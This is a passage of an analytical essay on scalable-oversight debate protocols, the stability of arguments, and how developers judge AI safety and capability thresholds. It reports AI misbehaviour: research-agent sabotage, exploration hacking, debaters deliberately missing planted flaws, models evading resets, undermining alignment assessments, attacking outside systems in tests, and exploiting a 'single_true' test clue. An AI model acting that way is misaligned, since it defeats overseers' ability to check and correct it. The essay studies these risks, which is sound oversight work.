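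The paper assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. For small circuits this hardly matters, since honest debaters only have to evaluate each gate. For problems that nobody can evaluate in full, Bob might have to find an error as hard to find as the factor of x. The paper leaves open how much a judge must read when debaters have limited power, and when some steps require human judgment. A person may need hours to judge such a step, even if the verdict is only one bit.

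### Proofs without an opponent

A condition like stability also appears in methods that have no second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) have a single AI system prove to a much weaker verifier that it carried out a computation correctly, including steps that depend on human judgment. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable judgments, the verifier has to check them all.

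Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the verdicts are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample whose size grows roughly as 1/ε.

Robustness is stricter than stability. If the output stays the same despite errors in a share ε of the verdicts, ρ for the whole computation is below 1/ε. But a conclusion that depends on just one verdict out of a thousand has ρ = 1 and is not robust, because an error in that verdict overturns it. In the tree of 729 laboratory reports, at least 64 must be wrong to overturn unanimous support, so 1/ε is between 11 and 12. The factor ρ<sup>d</sup> under the random-check protocol, 1.5<sup>6</sup>, is also in that range.

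One suggestion for making tasks robust is to rephrase questions, or to ask several people and take the majority answer. As with stability, a majority vote does not help if the conclusion depends on every part of the argument.

Other debate protocols can do without the stability condition if the verdicts follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at very few points, so checking one random point usually exposes a false set of answers. It is hard to see how this could apply to human judgment, because people would have to judge points that have no meaning to them.

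Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work such proofs require by resetting the AI system to a saved state between questions, so that it cannot adapt one answer to another. In their tests, a program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for the human. The robust computations they tested involved up to 67 million calls to this program, and the verifier needed a median of about 76. The method still requires robustness, and it fails if the AI system can store notes somewhere that the reset does not reach.

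### Aiming for an honest guess

AISI suggests a weaker requirement than correctness. On questions that debate cannot settle, Alice would at least have to give her honest best guess. AISI's trial definition requires that no small computation with access to Alice's abilities can distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones much better than chance.

Suppose the question is whether the smaller prime factor of x ends in 1. Alice can only guess, but her guesses are honest because she can't compute which of them are wrong. If she says that x is prime, her answer is dishonest because the quick test shows that it is false.

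The definition seems to have a gap, because Alice might pass if she answered every question wrongly, as there would be no correct runs to compare with the incorrect ones. To close it, the definition could also require that no such computation give better answers than she does.

AISI hopes that honesty would require less stability than correctness, but leaves this open. Aiming only for honesty might help when Alice makes an innocent mistake, such as misinterpreting the question. It is less clear how it would help with the program of a hundred functions. Alice's answer there is already honest and correct, and she loses because Bob spreads out his errors, which a lower standard for her answer does not prevent.

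### Knowing where a flaw would be

Barnes hopes for a protocol that shows whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if an argument had one. They would know where to find a flaw in the proof that the quick primality test is reliable, but not in the factoring intervals. A judge who could distinguish these cases could trust some honest arguments even when their human-readable form is long and unstable.

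If Bob would find a flaw with probability h when one exists, then searching and finding none raises the odds that the argument is sound by a factor of 1/(1 − h). For h = 0.9 the factor is 10, whatever ρ is. If he can check only one of a hundred functions, chosen at random, h may be as low as 0.01, which gives a factor of 1.01. Li and colleagues raise the related possibility that a protocol might get past their barrier by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

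Measuring h is difficult. Developers could plant errors in copies of the argument and count how many Bob finds, but a liar may hide flaws better than the developers do. If Bob is arguing against a true claim, he could also miss the planted errors on purpose, so that his failure to find a real one seems less significant. Such a protocol also would not help in cases like Barnes's translation model, where there may be no argument that people can check.

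### The protocols compared

The costs in the table leave out constant factors, some of which are very large.

| Protocol | Debaters' power | What they write out | Required of the argument | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recursive debate | Unlimited | One branch | No stability | One verdict |
| Doubly-efficient debate, clear-cut verdicts | Enough to carry out every step | Every step | Short enough to write out | One verdict, and debaters' work of about T |
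| Doubly-efficient debate, varying verdicts | Enough to carry out every step many times | Every step | Short enough to write out, with a small K | K² verdicts, and debaters' work of about K²T |
| Debate with the least reading | Unlimited | Every step of the judge's calculation | An exact rule for every step | Reading about log<sub>2</sub>(s) bits |
| Prover-estimator debate | Limited, with a larger Bob | One branch | Stable and A-provable | ρ<sup>d</sup> debates for a training signal, and a Bob whose size grows steeply with q |
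| Debate with random checks | Limited, and Bob needs no knowledge of the subject | One branch, with an answer to every subclaim along it | Stable and A-provable | ρ<sup>d</sup> debates for each question |
| Single prover with resets | Limited, with no opponent | Only the entries the verifier asks for, after carrying out every step | Robust to a share ε of wrong verdicts | 1/ε verdicts, and prover's work of about T |

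## Are judgments about the safety of AI systems stable?

Claims that an AI system is safe tend to be unstable because they cover everything the system might do. Suppose a developer correctly claims that a model commits no sabotage in any of 1,000 kinds of task. This claim is an AND, like the claim that a program has no bugs, and has ρ = 1,000. If the model does commit sabotage, a critic needs only one recorded case to show it, and ρ = 1.

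Testing doesn't remove this asymmetry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The evaluation group Apollo Research had Astra label data for a simulated study, and the prompt explained what harm inaccurate labels would do. Astra gave no false labels in 20,000 runs. A single false label would have shown that such failures occur, but 20,000 runs without one are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of 0.015%.

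### Deploying and delaying

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their protocol "errs on the side of safety" when it rejects a true but unstable argument. This holds if the prover is arguing that a system is safe and the developer deploys it only once the argument succeeds. If the developer instead deploys unless someone proves that the system is dangerous, rejecting a true but unstable argument favours deployment. The protocol would still accept an argument based on a demonstrated failure, but it might reject a forecast of harm with many premises, such as Carlsmith's.

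Delay also has drawbacks. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, so most defenders had to wait for a tool that could find flaws in their software. A developer who always waits for a stable proof of safety might never release a useful system, even one that would make others safer.

### A safety case that relies on debate

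A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger it examines is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

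The case makes three main assumptions. The debaters must not avoid well-rewarded strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, which is called exploration hacking. The debate protocol must prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, which in prover-estimator debate requires stability. And human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough. The developer then has to defend four claims:

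1. Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because debate training continues.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The conclusion needs all four claims, so ρ is 4 if they are true. Most of the four depend on further claims, and counting only those that Buhl and colleagues do not split further gives about 17 for the agent alone. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, there would be a 42% chance that all 17 were true.

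Other parts of the case can compensate for each other's failures. Buhl and colleagues list six possible ways to detect or rule out exploration hacking, and one that worked well could be enough. They also propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. This stops a false paper if even one debate reaches the correct verdict, but it can also reject more true papers. If each debate wrongly rejected 5% of true papers, ten independent debates would reject about 40% of them.

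The fourth claim is more stable because successful sabotage should take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, all of them good, and sabotage would take 500 bad ones. The argument that the run is harmless then has ρ = 10,000/500 = 20. If one bad action could cause a disaster, ρ would be 10,000. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their case to settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

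### Where the case relies on stability

The second claim compares debate with an ideal procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a human to judge each branch. Training only gets close to equilibrium, so debate can at best reproduce a slightly disturbed version of this procedure. Buhl and colleagues therefore need to show that small disturbances rarely change the answer. They write that they "are not yet sure how to support this claim" and leave its evidence box blank.

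They think usefulness requires stability but safety may not, because the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions. In the published protocol, however, Alice always answers yes or no, and the soundness theorem limits only her average reward. If a tenth of the agent's research questions had no stable argument, the theorem would no longer guarantee a low error rate, so the second claim would lose its support. The developers would need some way to recognise those questions and ignore the answers.

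Research questions may be especially difficult in this respect. One example in the sketch is how an AI agent should store context while operating a computer. As in the physics debates of 2020, an expert's instinct may be right but hard to turn into a short argument.

### Systematic human error

Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to average out during training, but not systematic ones. If most judges find a certain kind of false claim convincing, training rewards the debater for making it.

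Stability limits how much such errors grow, but they can still grow at every level of the tree. If each human verdict is wrong with probability s, the conclusion can be wrong with probability up to ρ<sup>d</sup>s. With ρ = 2 and d = 5 levels, a 3% error rate at the bottom allows an error rate of up to 96% at the top. Random errors would rarely combine so badly, but a shared bias could affect exactly the verdicts that determine the conclusion.

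Developers could hold trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the judges against known answers. But the judges might do worse in other fields, and may have biases nobody has thought to test for. Developers would also have to decide how much error is acceptable. If a model stands in for the judges, developers would need further evidence that it imitates them faithfully and doesn't deliberately misrepresent them.

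A judge who sees only one subclaim cannot detect some errors. For example, Alice might use "safe" in different senses in different subclaims, so each could be true even though together they do not support the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate does not penalise this, whereas protocols that let one debater cross-examine the other about earlier answers do. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

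The same human judgments guide the original training, the training during deployment and the checks on finished papers. A single bias in those judgments could therefore undermine the second, third and fourth claims together. Repeating the debate about a paper would not help, because every debate could end in the same wrong verdict.

### Decisions near a capability threshold

Developers already make judgments of this kind when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. It had not established that the model could do this.

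On 7 August 2026, OpenAI likewise wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

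*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test involving known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training. More convincingly, it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours, but OpenAI found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release.

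The verdict still depends on what "many" and "well-protected" mean. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If OpenAI had required success against targets like these, Irregular's results would have counted against the verdict. The exact verdict mattered less because OpenAI had started adding safeguards as soon as it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

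OpenAI concluded from several proxy tests that Astra was below the Critical level in biology. The table gives the best score OpenAI reported for an Astra model on four of those tests.

| What the model predicts | Astra's score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
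| How bacterial viruses and their hosts will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The first score is the closest to its threshold, and a threshold of 0.52 would have reversed that test's result. OpenAI calls all of these thresholds preliminary, and it set the last three partly through internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts. If one high score were enough to require stronger safeguards, the conclusion that they aren't needed would depend on every test and every threshold.

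### A threshold judged by survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Most of the automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The external evaluator METR examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

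Five of the 16 employees did not at first choose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Fifteen employees ended up below 50%. The other never answered the question directly, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a negative answer.

If the verdict had required every employee to rule out the threshold, the first set of answers would have reversed it. Under a majority rule, both sets of answers would have supported it, with ρ falling from 11/3 ≈ 3.7 to 15/7 ≈ 2.1. By that measure the survey was fairly stable, but it did not measure whether the risk was very low. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have chosen the same answer. The survey's title and wording may also have influenced all the employees in the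 same direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, so even a correct answer to the survey question would not be enough to determine the risk.

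For later models, the margin seems to have narrowed. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the system card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that progress on an index of AI capabilities accelerated by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen for the change in trend. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the research threshold, because it attributed the acceleration to human researchers rather than AI. That judgment could change if the attribution is wrong.

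Anthropic has become less certain about other thresholds too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 concluded that the model could not help create new biological or chemical weapons to the degree Anthropic's threshold describes, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

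One response is to rely less on thresholds. *Section 2*, from the same unofficial summary, describes how Anthropic's February 2026 policy gives more weight to overall assessments of risk. This avoids a sudden change in safeguards when a score moves slightly, but makes the rule harder for outsiders to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wants developers to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems harmless, but expects them to change or work around the threshold instead.

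### How much test results depend on the test

The results of safety tests can change a lot depending on the instructions and how evaluators count successes. The table shows four examples from OpenAI's system card for Astra.

| What evaluators measured | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on outside systems during a simulated security exercise | 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules did not mention internet access | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the rules more clearly excluded it |
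| False labels in the simulated study | 17 of 10,000 runs without an explanation of the harm | 0 of 20,000 runs with an explanation |
| Long, simulated cyberattacks | 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once | 59% average success rate |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 48% of questions answered correctly | 63% after adjusting for refusals |

In AISI's security exercise, clearer rules cut the rate of attacks by a factor of 30, but even a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 attacks in a million similar runs. OpenAI had designed a related test in which Astra could attack nearby infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests. AISI's exercise gave a clear counterexample to the conclusion that Astra stays within its limits, which a developer might have drawn from OpenAI's test alone.

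Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned this in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the earlier model GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. Awareness could also inflate rates of misbehaviour, since a model may behave badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

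Some comparisons hold up better. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, at least on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. It is much weaker evidence on whether 34 serious cases are few enough.

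A test can also contain a clue that its designers overlooked. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to choose which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out that only one would bind, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI retired the test.

### Several safeguards, or one shared assumption?

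Judgments about safety may be stable because harm often requires several safeguards to fail. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, checks its conversations with separate classifiers, monitors its actions and investigates suspicious accounts. If any one of these safeguards would prevent a particular attack, the argument that the attack will fail is an OR with ρ = 1. Buhl and colleagues similarly hope to combine debate with behavioural tests and evidence from a model's internal workings, so that a flaw in one argument would not invalidate the whole case.

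Judgments are also more stable when a model is far from the threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Modest errors in the underlying tests would probably not reverse that judgment, but they could easily reverse one about a model just below the threshold.

The opposing view is that safeguards often depend on the same assumption, like the eleven tests from one misread specification. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail in one case in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always share a cause. The argument has ρ = 1 in both cases, so a low ρ does not show that the extra safeguards add protection.

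Evidence about a model's intentions can have this problem. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes one claim based on an assessment of the model's alignment, and another that the model is unable to undermine that assessment. If the model can undermine it, the assessment may be worthless as evidence, so the two claims do not work as separate safeguards.

Biological risk assessments may also share an assumption, since many rely on the idea that making a weapon takes practical skills that people cannot learn from text. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that this idea gives a false sense of security, and cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If the paper is right, several reassuring tests could all be wrong for the same reason.

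Developers can be mistaken about which safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover its contractors' conversations until April 2026. A safety argument that counted the filters as a second line of defence was wrong about those conversations for eleven months.

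Alice can add the shared assumption as a subclaim, which raises ρ by only 1, but she then has to show that it is true. For many behavioural tests, the assumption is that a model acts the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. The results for Astra give developers little basis for assuming this.

Developers can do more about shared weaknesses if they look for them early. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment on the grounds that researchers mostly write them to justify a finished system. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This lets them add a backup with a different weakness while the design can still change.
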